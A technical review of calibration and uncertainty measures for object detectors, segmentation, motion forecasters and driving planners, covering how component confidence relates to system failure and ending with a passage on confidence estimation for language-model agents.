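D-ECE gives the same credit to a box that barely passes the IoU rule and one that fits perfectly. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) propose a localisation-aware measure, LaECE, that takes the fit into account. With the boxes of one class sorted into bins $D_j$ by confidence, it is

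$$\text{LaECE} = \sum_j \frac{|D_j|}{|D|}\,\big|\text{conf}_j - \text{precision}_j \times \text{IoU}_j\big|,$$

where $\text{IoU}_j$ is the average over the correct boxes in the bin. The result is then averaged over classes. If the 76 correct pedestrian boxes have an average IoU of 0.8, their confidence should be 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The detector that was perfectly calibrated by D-ECE is now overconfident by 0.19.

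LaECE is easy to lower without improving the detector. Oksuz and colleagues added dummy boxes, one pixel in size and with zero confidence. These match no object, so they are perfectly calibrated and bring the average error down. Adding 80 of them to the pedestrian example would halve the error to 0.095. Real detectors produce similar clutter. ATSS, for example, output an average of 86 boxes per COCO image, for about seven objects. Oksuz and colleagues therefore remove low-confidence boxes before measuring, but the result then depends on the confidence threshold. Researchers often use 0.30 for every detector. Kuzucu and colleagues found that Cal-DETR, which was specially trained for good calibration, did better than temperature scaling at that threshold but worse at all the others.

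LaECE₀ is a proposed version of LaECE in which confidence should equal the expected IoU. A box with an IoU of 0.48 should get a confidence of 0.48, whereas under LaECE with the usual cutoff it should get 0. This removes the arbitrary choice of cutoff but makes the score ambiguous. A confidence of 0.5 could mean that there is certainly a pedestrian but the box fits badly, or that the box would fit perfectly but there is only an even chance that anyone is there. A car that should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1 in 1,000 can't use a number that combines that probability with how well the box fits.

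Improving one measure can make another worse. The figures below are for a detector called D-DETR on COCO, with two corrections by Kuzucu and colleagues. Platt scaling is like temperature scaling but also shifts the scores up or down.

| Correction | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 13.2% |
| Platt scaling, fitted for D-ECE | 0.9% | 16.3% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for LaECE | 10.2% | 8.9% |

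Averaging D-ECE over several IoU cutoffs, as *Beyond Classification* (2023) does, does not solve the problem. A box with an IoU of 0.6 is correct at a cutoff of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75. If its confidence is $p$, its error is $1-p$ at the first cutoff and $p$ at the second, so the average is 0.5 whatever the confidence.

These averages can also hide differences between parts of an image. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), an early paper on D-ECE, found that calibration error increased towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping out from the side first appears.

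### Before or after the clean-up

Many detectors first propose hundreds of boxes, then delete duplicates and boxes with low confidence. Measured calibration can differ before and after this clean-up. Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*. They counted a box as matching an object if the IoU was above 0.5. Unlike D-ECE, their evaluation included missed objects, recording each as a prediction of "background" with probability 1. They also checked the probability of every class, not just the top one.

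In photographs of giraffes and elephants, the Faster R-CNN detector's raw boxes were underconfident about the animals, but the boxes left after the clean-up were overconfident. The calibration error over all classes rose from 0.077 to 0.140, while the error for the top class alone fell from 0.080 to 0.061, so whether the clean-up helped depends on the measure. The scoring may explain part of the change, because it allowed several raw boxes to match the same animal but only one final box to do so. The final boxes matter most in a deployed system because the rest of the system receives only those.

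Huseljic and colleagues also tested the detectors on photographs containing none of COCO's 80 object classes. The detectors labelled nearly everything in them as background, with high probability. As an example of the problem, they describe a detector trained only on traffic, which could not distinguish a flock of sheep on the road from an empty road.

### Predicted positions and paths

When the output is a position, calibration usually concerns ranges. For example, the true position should fall inside the 80% range 80% of the time. In *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty*, Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2023) studied a detector that also predicts how uncertain each box's position is. The predicted uncertainties were miscalibrated on two collections of driving images, and recalibration reduced the calibration error by a factor of up to 15. The predicted uncertainty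 did correlate with how far away an object was and how much of it was hidden.

A motion forecaster typically predicts several possible paths and gives each a probability. Suppose it predicts that a pedestrian at the kerb will wait (0.7) or cross (0.3). In 100 such scenes, 70 pedestrians wait and 30 cross, but 10 of those who cross walk slowly and end 3 metres short of the predicted point. If a path counts as correct when it ends within 4 metres of the pedestrian, the crossing path is right 30% of the time and its confidence is calibrated. If the limit is 2 metres, the path is right 20% of the time and its confidence is too high.

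The evaluator must also decide whether to score each moment separately or all of them together. Suppose a forecaster predicts a region for each of ten moments, and each region has a 90% chance of containing the pedestrian. If misses at different moments are independent, all ten regions contain the pedestrian only 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If the same 10% of pedestrians account for every miss, all ten do so 90% of the time. Planning a car's path past pedestrians requires the figure for the whole walk and for everyone nearby. The size of the region also matters, because a region covering the whole street will always contain the pedestrian but won't help the car steer around them.

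### Pixels, objects and whole images

Segmentation networks give a label and a confidence to each pixel, so the most obvious test treats every pixel as a separate prediction. Suppose an image has 1,000,000 pixels, of which 1,000 show a pedestrian and the rest show road. A network that labels every pixel as road with confidence 0.999 is right on 99.9% of them, so its ECE is zero, even though a test that counted objects instead of pixels would show that it missed the only pedestrian.

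Some networks outline each object separately, so evaluators can compute IoU from the outlines instead of boxes. Kuzucu and colleagues did this on a dataset with about 1,000 classes, many of them rare. Recalibration lowered LaECE₀ from 25.5% to 17.6% for one standard network, still about twice the error of recalibrated detectors on COCO.

Using confidence to choose which images a person should check requires combining all the pixel scores into one number per image. The average is a poor choice when the problem covers only a few pixels. Suppose most pixels have a confidence of 0.99. An unclear patch of 1,000 pixels at 0.50 lowers the image's average only from 0.990 to 0.9895. In a harmless image with many objects, 20,000 pixels along the outlines might have a confidence of 0.60 because the exact edges are hard to place. That image's average is 0.982, so it would go to the reviewer before the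 image with the unclear patch.

Oksuz and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for boxes. They used 45,000 images with familiar kinds of object and 110,000 images with none, and took 1 minus a box's confidence as its uncertainty. With Faster R-CNN, adding up the uncertainties of all the boxes gave an AUROC of 0.21 for picking out the unfamiliar images, far worse than guessing. Averaging them gave 0.84, and averaging only the two most confident boxes gave 0.94. The sum probably did badly because it grows with the number of boxes, and images with familiar objects tend to have many.

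An AUROC of 0.94 is compatible with the finding that detectors can't recognise unfamiliar objects, because the score it evaluates is high whenever the detector has no confident detections. That score would flag an empty road as readily as a flock of sheep, and would probably miss the sheep if there were a clearly visible car beside them.

### A rescue robot moves from simulation to reality

*Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) tests two models built for a four-legged search-and-rescue robot. Both were tested on 52 simulated images of a disaster arena and 72 photographs of a real arena built to the same design. One model is a terrain classifier that labels small square patches as ground, grass, gravel or wood. The other is a segmentation network that assigns each pixel to one of nine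 classes, including victims and several materials, or leaves it unlabelled if the network's confidence is too low.

They looked at three forms of evidence about uncertainty: uncorrected calibration, calibration after a correction fitted on simulated images, and conformal prediction sets.

| | Classifier, simulated | Classifier, real | Segmentation, simulated | Segmentation, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
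| Accuracy | 60.4% | 58.1% | 54.0% | 98.5% |
| ECE, uncorrected | 0.385 | 0.403 | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| ECE, temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.201 | 0.642 |
| ECE, isotonic regression | 0.044 | 0.071 | 0.301 | 0.248 |
| Share of pixels labelled | n/a | n/a | 6.0% | 1.0% |

The segmentation network labelled only 1% of the pixels in the real arena, and its accuracy and ECE covered only those pixels. By both measures it seems to improve enormously there, but Argüello Ron and colleagues call the improvement an artefact of abstention. They warn that a model can silently leave difficult parts of a scene unlabelled. This network would have passed a test based on accuracy, or on accuracy and ECE together.

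The low ECE is clearly weak evidence about the scene as a whole. It is less certain that the network avoided the difficult parts. More than 90% of the fall in labelled pixels came from S100, a rescue-specific class. Labelling a patch of grass, gravel or wood as S100 counted as an error, so using the label less could by itself have raised the measured accuracy. The results also don't show how much of each scene the network should have labelled.

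The corrections worked well for the classifier and badly for the segmentation network. Temperature scaling, fitted on simulated images, sharply lowered the network's confidence. On the real images, where 98.5% of the scored labels were right, this made the network hugely underconfident.

The study tested conformal prediction only on the terrain classifier, which has five outputs including one for background. The standard method returned all five for every patch, so its sets always contained the true class but were useless. The classifier usually put nearly all its probability on one class, whether or not it was right, so the method could not separate plausible classes from implausible ones. A method that adjusts its cutoff after each result did better. With a target of 90%, its sets contained the true class 90.7% of the time, but they still held 3.5 of the five classes on average. It also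 requires the true terrain label after each prediction, which a robot in a collapsed building can rarely get.

Argüello Ron and colleagues, who tested only one arena, recommend reporting accuracy, calibration, the share of the scene labelled and the size of the prediction sets together. Reporting all four would have exposed the problem here.

### Why video frames are not separate tests

The terrain classifier's ECE rose by 0.018 from simulated to real images. If each of the 8,058 simulated patches and 11,413 real ones is an independent test, the 95% interval for the rise is 0.005 to 0.032. But patches from the same image share lighting, camera position and a stretch of ground. When the researchers grouped patches by image, the interval became about three times as wide, from −0.022 to 0.059, so the classifier's calibration may not have got worse. We would expect an interval that wide from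 about a ninth as many independent patches.

Consecutive video frames have the same problem, because a pedestrian who is hard to see in one frame is usually still hard to see in the next, a fraction of a second later. If $n$ frames come from clips of $m$ frames each, and the correlation between results in the same clip is $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

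independent frames. Suppose a detector is right on 95% of 10,000 frames, from 100 clips of 100 frames each. If the frames were independent, the margin of error would be 0.4 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only about 200 independent frames, and the margin is 3 points.

Dividing the frames at random into calibration and test sets makes the problem worse, because nearly every test frame then has a near-copy in the calibration set. The result shows how well the detector does on trips it was calibrated on, not on new ones. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping each trip in one set and treating trips, not frames, as the unit when computing margins of error.

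Dependence between frames also affects how serious the 24 missed pedestrians are, as it did for the drone whose errors all came from fog. If the detector misses different people in each frame, a car's planner can usually recover. Recovery is much harder if the detector misses the same 24 people every time, perhaps because they are wearing dark clothes at night. The calibration error can be zero in both cases.

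## Whether a component's confidence predicts failure of the whole system

Whether a car crashes depends on which errors happen together, what the car is doing at the time and how its planner responds, even if every part reports a well-calibrated confidence and everyone agrees on what counts as a correct box or path. In tests with robots and simulated cars, some uncertainty scores predicted failures well, while others predicted the whole system's performance poorly.

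### Parts that fail together

To avoid a pedestrian, a car may have to detect her and then forecast where she will walk. Suppose the detector and the forecaster each report a confidence of 0.90 in every scene and each is right in 90 scenes out of 100, so both have an ECE of zero. If they fail in the same 10 scenes, both work in 90. If they never fail in the same scene, both work in only 80. Independent failures would give 81. For parts that work with probabilities $a$ and $b$,

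$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\leq\; P(\text{both work}) \;\leq\; \min(a, b).$$

Calibration gives the engineer $a$ and $b$, but not the position between these limits.

For a chain of parts that must all work, the lower limit on reliability is still useful. The chain's failure probability is at most the sum of its parts' failure probabilities. A chain of ten parts that each fail 1% of the time therefore fails at most 10% of the time, however their errors are related, so an engineer who can accept that rate doesn't need to assume the errors are independent.

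Redundant parts are a harder case. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss an obstacle 1% of the time, and the car is in danger only if both miss it. That happens between 0% and 1% of the time. Independence would give 0.01%, so the true figure could be 100 times as high. Even a weak link between the failures matters. If each sensor fails with probability $p$ and the correlation between their failures is $\rho$, then

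$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p).$$

If two sensors each fail with probability $p = 0.01$ and their failures have correlation $\rho = 0.1$, both fail in 0.11% of scenes, 11 times as often as if they failed independently. The correlation does not change how well calibrated each sensor is. To estimate $\rho$, an engineer needs records of both sensors in the same scenes, and needs a great many scenes because independent sensors would fail together only once in 10,000.

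Agreement between detectors can also be misleading. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes two real-road tests in which a person partly hid a stop sign from an approaching car. At 25 mph, the detectors at first agreed that there was no sign. At 10 mph, confidence in the sign was high at first and then reversed. A planner that treated agreement or early confidence as proof would have been wrong in both tests.

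### The same error in different situations

A missed obstacle matters more when a car should already be braking hard than when it has plenty of room. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a car at an intersection. In the model, perception failures in some braking states led only to serious accidents, while failures in others led only to minor ones. This result follows from the model's assumptions and isn't field evidence, but it illustrates why a single failure rate for the detector isn't enough to work out the harm.

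Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, propose that engineers use the risk of a crash in each driving situation to decide how uncertain perception may be. For example, slight roughness in the road surface affects only comfort, while a big pothole affects safety. They treat a classifier's accuracy on a test set as only one input to an estimate of its uncertainty in use. Other inputs include how well the tests cover the situations the car will meet, what its sensors can pick up, and how often labellers disagree.

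Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, turn this idea into a calculation. Let $z$ be the type of situation, such as another vehicle being near or far, and let $l$ describe a component's output, including both how uncertain it was and whether it was wrong. If the system may fail with a probability of at most $\alpha$, the requirement is

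$$\sum_z P(z) \sum_l P(l \mid z)\, P(\text{failure} \mid l, z) < \alpha.$$

The component determines $P(l \mid z)$. The last factor depends on the parts that receive its output.

Suppose a forecaster is wrong in 10% of encounters with pedestrians, and the car is allowed to pass too close in at most 1% of encounters. The planner slows down when the forecaster is uncertain. The car passes too close in 0.1% of encounters when the forecast is right, 2% when it is wrong but flagged as uncertain, and 20% when it is wrong and not flagged. If the forecaster flags half its errors, the car passes too close in 0.09% + 0.10% + 1.00% = 1.19% of all encounters, which is over the limit. If it flags 70% of them, the rate falls to 0.83%. The engineer can therefore calculate what share of errors the forecaster must flag for this planner to meet the limit. With a planner that ignores uncertainty, the rate is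 2.09% however many errors are flagged.

Deglurkar and colleagues argue from this that an uncertainty score has no meaning apart from how the rest of the system uses it. To estimate the last factor for a driving system, they ran the planner on recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore, keeping each forecast fixed while varying the uncertainty value from 0 to 1. One version of the planner ignored the value. When uncertainty was high, a second version kept further from the nearest road user, and a third stayed closer to the centre of the lane.

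Researchers also studied a system on a Boeing aircraft that looks for vehicles on the runway before landing. A detector draws boxes around possible vehicles and gives each box a confidence score, and a tracker then decides whether an object exists. One version of the tracker treated each score as the probability that the object was there. Two others used the average and spread of recent scores and compared them with earlier data. Only the first version needs a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance that the object is there. The other two need high scores to be more common for real vehicles than for false detections.

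The calculation treats each pass through the software as a single decision. In a moving robot, each decision also affects what the sensors record next.

### Closed-loop shift

Suppose an indoor robot's detector misses 2% of chairs viewed from the front and 20% of chairs viewed from the side. If the robot views 90% of chairs from the front and 10% from the side, the detector misses 3.8% overall, and an engineer calibrates its confidence score on that basis. The correction makes the robot more cautious, so it takes wider routes around the furniture. It now views half the chairs from the side, and the detector misses 11%. Using the calibrated score has changed the data on which the calibration depended, even though the furniture and the detector are the same.

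Dixit, Mei and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift in *Perceive With Confidence* (2024). They studied it with a four-legged robot that had to cross an 8 by 8 metre room without hitting any chairs. An existing neural network drew three-dimensional boxes around the chairs, and the planner treated any visible space outside the boxes as free. The corrections they tested enlarged every box by a fixed margin, chosen by conformal prediction.

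Their remedy is to choose a margin that doesn't depend on the robot's route. They generated 400 simulated rooms with one to five chairs each and fixed 2,000 positions from which a robot might look. For each room $i$, they computed the smallest margin that works from all of them:

$$U_i = \min\{q : \text{boxes enlarged by } q \text{ cover every visible chair from every position}\}.$$

They then picked a margin large enough for at least 85% of new rooms, with a small allowance for calibrating on only 400 rooms. If the new rooms come from the same source, the enlarged boxes should cover every visible chair from every position in the set in at least 85% of them. The planner can then take any route between those positions, and if it never leaves the perceived free space, it will avoid collisions in at least 85% of the rooms.

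Guarding against the worst position requires a much larger margin. In simulation it was 0.75 metres, compared with 0.05 metres for a method that averaged over positions. The larger margin shrinks a 1.8-metre passage between two chairs to less than half a metre. The robot regains some of this space as it moves, because it counts a spot as occupied only if every set of boxes so far has covered it. This is safe only because the margin holds from every position.

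In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot with the worst-case margin had no collisions, but it reached its goal slightly less often than robots with the other methods. Dixit and colleagues then tested the real robot in 30 arrangements of chairs, using a margin of 0.73 metres, and it was safe in 27 of them (90%). With the averaging method, which had a margin of 0.02 metres, part of a chair counted as free space at some point in every trial, and the robot hit a chair in half of them. The advantage is convincing, but 30 trials can't confirm the promised 85% safety rate, since the result is compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 98%.

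The guarantee also covers only stationary chairs in rooms like those used for calibration. Extending it to moving pedestrians would be difficult because their positions depend partly on what the robot does.

One side experiment shows that a component's errors can be only weakly related to system failure. It changed only the planner, giving ten times more weight to the distance remaining to the goal.

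| Margin | Planner's weight on remaining distance | Trials with a misdetection | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over positions | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Averaged over positions | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst case | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst case | 10 | 2% | 0% |

With the averaging method, misdetections became somewhat more common but collisions became much rarer. A trial counted as a misdetection if the perceived free space overlapped any chair at any time, even one the robot never went near. Eliminating misdetections did prevent collisions, but among the systems that still had misdetections, the one with more of them had fewer collisions.

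### Three forecasters with one planner

Some car planners use the forecaster's uncertainty estimates directly, so calibration might be expected to matter especially there. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) built a planner of this kind and connected it to three forecasters in turn.

Two of the forecasters, Trajectron++ and HAICU, are neural networks with nearly the same design. Each predicts several possible paths for every nearby vehicle and, for each moment on each path, an ellipse of likely positions. HAICU also takes class uncertainty as input, such as a 70% chance that an object is a pedestrian and a 30% chance that it is a cyclist. The third forecaster is a baseline that assumes every vehicle will keep its current speed and direction, and it uses the same small ellipse at every moment.

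The planner takes the ellipse that should contain the other vehicle with a chosen probability, widens it to allow for the size of both vehicles, and keeps the car's centre outside it. The car may drive where another vehicle could be if the ellipses are too small, or have no room to move if they are too large. Shah and colleagues designed the forbidden area to be the smallest that meets the chosen probability, so that differences in driving would come from the forecasts rather than from crude geometry.

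They tested the combinations in nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic, with other vehicles that react to the car. ECE here measures the gap between the stated probability that a region contains the true position and how often it does. Log loss can be negative because it uses probability densities, which can be greater than 1. The position error is for the best of five sampled paths. The driving score runs from 0 to 1 and is reported with standard errors.

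| Horizon and forecaster | ECE | Log loss | Position error | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s, HAICU | 0.19 | −1.68 | 0.38 m | 0.72 ± 0.05 |
| 3 s, Trajectron++ | 0.17 | −1.50 | 0.33 m | 0.64 ± 0.04 |
| 3 s, baseline | 0.08 | 40.15 | 0.57 m | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
| 8 s, HAICU | 0.13 | 1.95 | 5.70 m | 0.79 ± 0.04 |
| 8 s, Trajectron++ | 0.13 | 3.29 | 4.71 m | 0.55 ± 0.06 |
| 8 s, baseline | 0.14 | 1720 | 3.87 m | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

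ECE predicted driving performance poorly. At 3 seconds, HAICU had the worst ECE and the best driving score. At 8 seconds, the ECEs were almost equal, but the driving scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.79.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that HAICU drove best because it was better calibrated. They infer this from its lower log loss and entropy, not from ECE. Neither result establishes better calibration. A narrow forecast has low entropy even if it is badly calibrated. Log loss is a better overall measure than ECE, as the flattened scores on the 200 images showed, but it also depends on how accurate and narrow the forecasts are.

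Log loss did not predict the order of the driving scores either. The baseline had by far the worst log loss at both horizons, yet its driving score was second both times, ahead of Trajectron++. Its log loss is high because its ellipses have a standard deviation of only about 0.14 metres. If a vehicle ends up 4 metres from the predicted point, that one error adds about 400 to the log loss. ECE hardly distinguishes a vehicle 4 metres away from one 1 metre away, since both lie outside almost every region. Many vehicles in nuPlan keep a nearly constant velocity, which may be why the planner drove so well with the baseline.

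Shah and colleagues also note that forecasters with worse log loss tended to bring the car closer to a collision, measured by the time until it would hit something if everyone kept going. This was true at 3 seconds, but at 8 seconds the baseline left more time than Trajectron++ (1.69 seconds against 1.19), although the error ranges overlap heavily.

The error ranges of the driving scores also overlap, except that HAICU and the baseline both did clearly better than Trajectron++ at 8 seconds. Even without that overlap, three forecasters would be too few to show a reliable relationship between any measure and the driving scores.

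Shah and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation. They mainly wanted to test whether passing on class uncertainty helps, but nuPlan doesn't include class uncertainty. HAICU was trained on another dataset that does, and on that dataset it had a better log loss than Trajectron++ at 3 seconds (−1.48 against −1.14) but a worse ECE (0.20 against 0.16). They ran no driving test with class uncertainty, so the difference in driving must have some other source.

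One possible explanation is the size of the ellipses. The gap in entropy between the two networks implies that, at 8 seconds, Trajectron++'s typical ellipse had about 6.5 times the area of HAICU's. The car covered 43% of the human driver's distance with Trajectron++, compared with 68% with HAICU and 77% with the baseline. We would expect this if large ellipses had blocked the car's way.

### Changing only the stated uncertainty

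Another test by Shah and colleagues is more informative because it changes only the forecaster's uncertainty. They kept the predicted paths the same and multiplied the covariance matrix behind every ellipse by a factor between 1/4 and 5, which multiplies the ellipse's area by the same factor.

| Factor | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, HAICU | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
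| Driving score, Trajectron++ | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Both networks drove worse with large ellipses, so a component's stated uncertainty can affect the whole system. For HAICU, the gain from shrinking the ellipses to a third is within the margin of error, since most of these scores have a standard error of 0.04 or more. Shah and colleagues take this gain as a sign that HAICU's forecasts were too cautious. But they report driving results for each factor but not ECE, so we can't tell whether the best driving coincided with the best calibration.

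They also describe Trajectron++'s response as erratic, with no clear trend, and attribute this to poor calibration. Its progress and time to collision did vary irregularly, but its driving score fell at least as steadily as HAICU's. Even with ellipses a quarter of the original size, Trajectron++ scored only 0.58, so the size of the ellipses can't explain all of HAICU's advantage. For instance, Trajectron++ sometimes failed to predict that a vehicle might turn, and rescaling an ellipse in the wrong place doesn't help much.

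*SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer gain from passing uncertainty to a planner. Its system labels the area around the car as drivable or not, and the planner avoids paths through places where the label is uncertain. On difficult scenes, adding a drivability map with uncertainty raised the driving score from 59.7 to 69.2 out of 100. Adding the same kind of map without uncertainty raised it to 66.6, so uncertainty accounts for less than a third of the improvement. Uncertainty about the lines on a vector map did not help, with a score of 59.0. The other vehicles in this benchmark don't react to the car, so the scores don't reflect any problems a cautious path might cause for the driver behind.

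### Predicting when a simulated car will fail

The results are better when the uncertainty comes from the network that drives the car. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, studied a network that turns camera images directly into driving commands to keep a simulated car on a track at 30 mph. They collected 265 failures, some in bad weather that the network had not seen in training and others in sunshine with deliberately faulty versions of the network.

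The researchers measured uncertainty as the disagreement within an ensemble of networks and, separately, as the variation in one network's output over repeated runs with dropout. For each measure, they recorded scores during normal sunny driving and set a threshold that scores in those conditions should rarely exceed. Then they checked whether the score had crossed the threshold in the seconds before the car left the track. The table also includes SelfOracle, an earlier novelty detector that raises an alarm when it can't reconstruct the camera image well. The figures are averages over the three groups of tests.

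| Monitor | Failures caught, 1 s ahead | Failures caught, 3 s ahead | Alarms that were right, 1 s ahead | Alarms that were right, 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% | 88% | 81% | 77% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 84% | 100% | 89% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 83% | 39% | 34% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 64% | 67% | 53% |

This is a strong result, because earlier work on the same simulator had found that three seconds was enough time to prevent a failure at this speed. An ensemble of five did nearly as well as larger ensembles and took only 2.5 milliseconds per image, so the monitor could run in real time.

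The comparison with SelfOracle also supports distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from errors. In extreme weather, SelfOracle caught 95% of failures on average, not far behind the ensembles. With faulty networks in sunshine, where the images looked normal, it caught only 57%, while the ensemble of 10 caught 95%.

The result is limited evidence about real cars for two reasons. First, failures were very common in these tests, so a larger share of alarms were correct than would be on the road. The ensembles' threshold was meant to give a false alarm rate of 0.1% in normal driving. At that rate per second, a car that would otherwise leave the road once in ten hours would have about 36 false alarms for every real failure. Second, a single network makes up almost the whole system in this car. Grewal and colleagues leave cars with separate detection, forecasting and planning modules to future work.

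A larger study also found a strong link between uncertainty and failure, again for a network that does the driving. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained a driving network in simulated traffic and used dropout to measure its uncertainty both about which action to take and about how well things would turn out. They sorted 113,000 simulated drives by uncertainty into ten equal groups. The share of drives that ended in a collision, off the road or short of the goal was 1.01% in the least uncertain group and 14.96% in the most uncertain group.

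The separate rates for each kind of failure imply that the most uncertain tenth of drives contained at least about two fifths of all failures. Someone choosing which drives to review could save a lot of effort by starting with that group. But 85% of the drives in it went well, so treating every one as an emergency would mostly interrupt successful drives.

Marvi and colleagues also converted uncertainty into a probability of failure, using a formula fitted to other drives, and obtained an ECE of 0.014. That figure is weak evidence, since giving every drive the average failure rate would also produce an ECE near zero. The steep rise across the ten groups is much better evidence, but it doesn't show how early a warning would come, because they sorted completed drives. Their network also receives the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly, so the results don't cover cases where a camera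 misses one.

Results were weaker for a planner that works from real sensor data. In *Centaur* (2025), the best of several uncertainty measures detected 62.8% of the planner's failures on a set of recorded scenes. In at least one failure, the planner was confident in a bad path.

### Calibrating on collisions

One way to narrow the gap between component and system is to calibrate on the system's failures instead of the component's errors. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, using models that answer questions about pictures. Each model received the view from a simulated car with the planned path drawn on it, and judged whether the path was safe. The correct answer was "unsafe" if the car would hit something within 2.5 seconds.

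When used as a safety check, the models' own answers missed most of the paths that led to a collision. Qwen flagged 4.6% of them and Cosmos flagged 39.1%. Marques and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal features, using known outcomes, and set its thresholds by conformal prediction, aiming to catch 90% of unsafe paths. Because collisions are rare, they fitted separate thresholds for safe and unsafe paths. They also gave more weight to examples from similar scenes.

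On scenarios not used for calibration, the monitor caught 89.6% of unsafe paths with Qwen and 88.4% with Cosmos. But it also raised an alarm for 51.8% of safe paths with Qwen and 44.5% with Cosmos. Of the 15,321 test images, 16% showed unsafe paths. For the Qwen monitor, the collision rate was about 25% among flagged paths and 4% among the others. The alarm therefore helps predict collisions, but not well enough to justify stopping every time it is raised.

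When Marques and colleagues applied the same procedure to the models' original scores, without the trained classifier, it flagged more than 99% of unsafe paths but also at least 95% of safe ones. With or without the classifier, calibration by conformal prediction gave roughly the guaranteed catch rate, but it could not make an uninformative score useful. The classifier improved the results because it had learned to connect certain features with collisions.

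### How reliable the simulated failures are

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, and whether a car fails can depend on which simulator is used. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compares results on the same road across several simulators. One driving model failed on a sharp left turn followed by a sharp right turn in two simulators but stayed in its lane in another. One of the two was Udacity, which Grewal and colleagues used. These differences were partly predictable, with a trained classifier reaching an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.89. A monitor that predicts failures in one simulator may therefore have learned patterns that are partly specific to that simulator.

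The collision count also depends on how other vehicles behave. Marvi and colleagues recorded collisions in 2.25% of drives in their main tests, where all the simulated vehicles could react, and in 9.5% of drives on nuPlan data, where the other vehicles replayed recorded paths and could not brake or swerve. They attribute the high nuPlan rate to this lack of reaction. Some of those collisions would probably not have happened among real drivers.

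*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports that CARLA, the simulator that Marques and colleagues used, can give different results on different runs even when the random settings for traffic are identical. A path that led to a collision in one run might be safe in the next, so a monitor's apparent mistake could be due to chance.

The same paper compares agents' driving scores with how often they correctly chose to stop or continue. An agent called BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score, 71.8, but made the right choice only 26% of the time, the lowest rate of any driving agent. Another, TF++, had the lowest driving score, 59.5, but made the right choice 49% of the time. So an uncertainty score that predicted low driving scores well could still miss many cases where the car should have stopped but did not.

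## Whether confidence methods carry over to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task over many turns, sending messages to a user and calling tools such as a search engine or an airline's booking database. Its actions are text, but it works in a closed loop as a robot does, because whatever a tool returns becomes part of the input for the next turn. Engineers want to use the model's confidence during a task to predict whether the whole task will succeed. In tests so far, confidence scores often predict success better than guessing, but the best score changes with the model and the task, and some scores are higher for failed runs than for successful ones.

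### From one label to a long run

To pick each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax to turn the logits into probabilities. Each chosen token therefore has a probability, as an image classifier's label does. Researchers also evaluate agents with the same measures they use for classifiers. They assign a confidence to each completed task, record whether it succeeded, and compute ECE, AUROC or a risk-coverage curve.

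Open-ended outputs make a model's probabilities harder to interpret. Suppose a model asked to name the capital of France gives probability 0.40 to "Paris", 0.35 to "It's Paris" and 0.20 to "The capital of France is Paris". No single answer exceeds 0.40, but together they give Paris a probability of 0.95. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use these three phrasings to explain why uncertainty should be measured over meanings rather than strings. They add that actions are harder to group than sentences, because whether two tool calls are equivalent depends on their consequences for the task.

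Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, give a formal description of such a run. At turn $i$ the agent takes an action $A_i$, such as a tool call or a message, and receives an observation $O_i$, such as a search result or a user's reply. The environment state $E_i$ holds the conversation so far and the contents of any database, which the agent can see only by querying it. The whole sequence is called a trajectory. If entropy is the measure of uncertainty $U$, the uncertainty of a trajectory with $T$ turns is a sum:

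$$U(E_0, O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \big[\, U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i) \,\big]$$

The first term covers uncertainty about the task and the user's opening request. Each turn then adds uncertainty about what the agent will do and what response it will receive. Ordinary question answering has one turn and only the action term. Token probabilities measure only the action terms, and the agent's model estimates the others poorly. When Oh and colleagues used it to estimate the probabilities of a simulated user's messages, the results differed markedly from the simulator's own probabilities.

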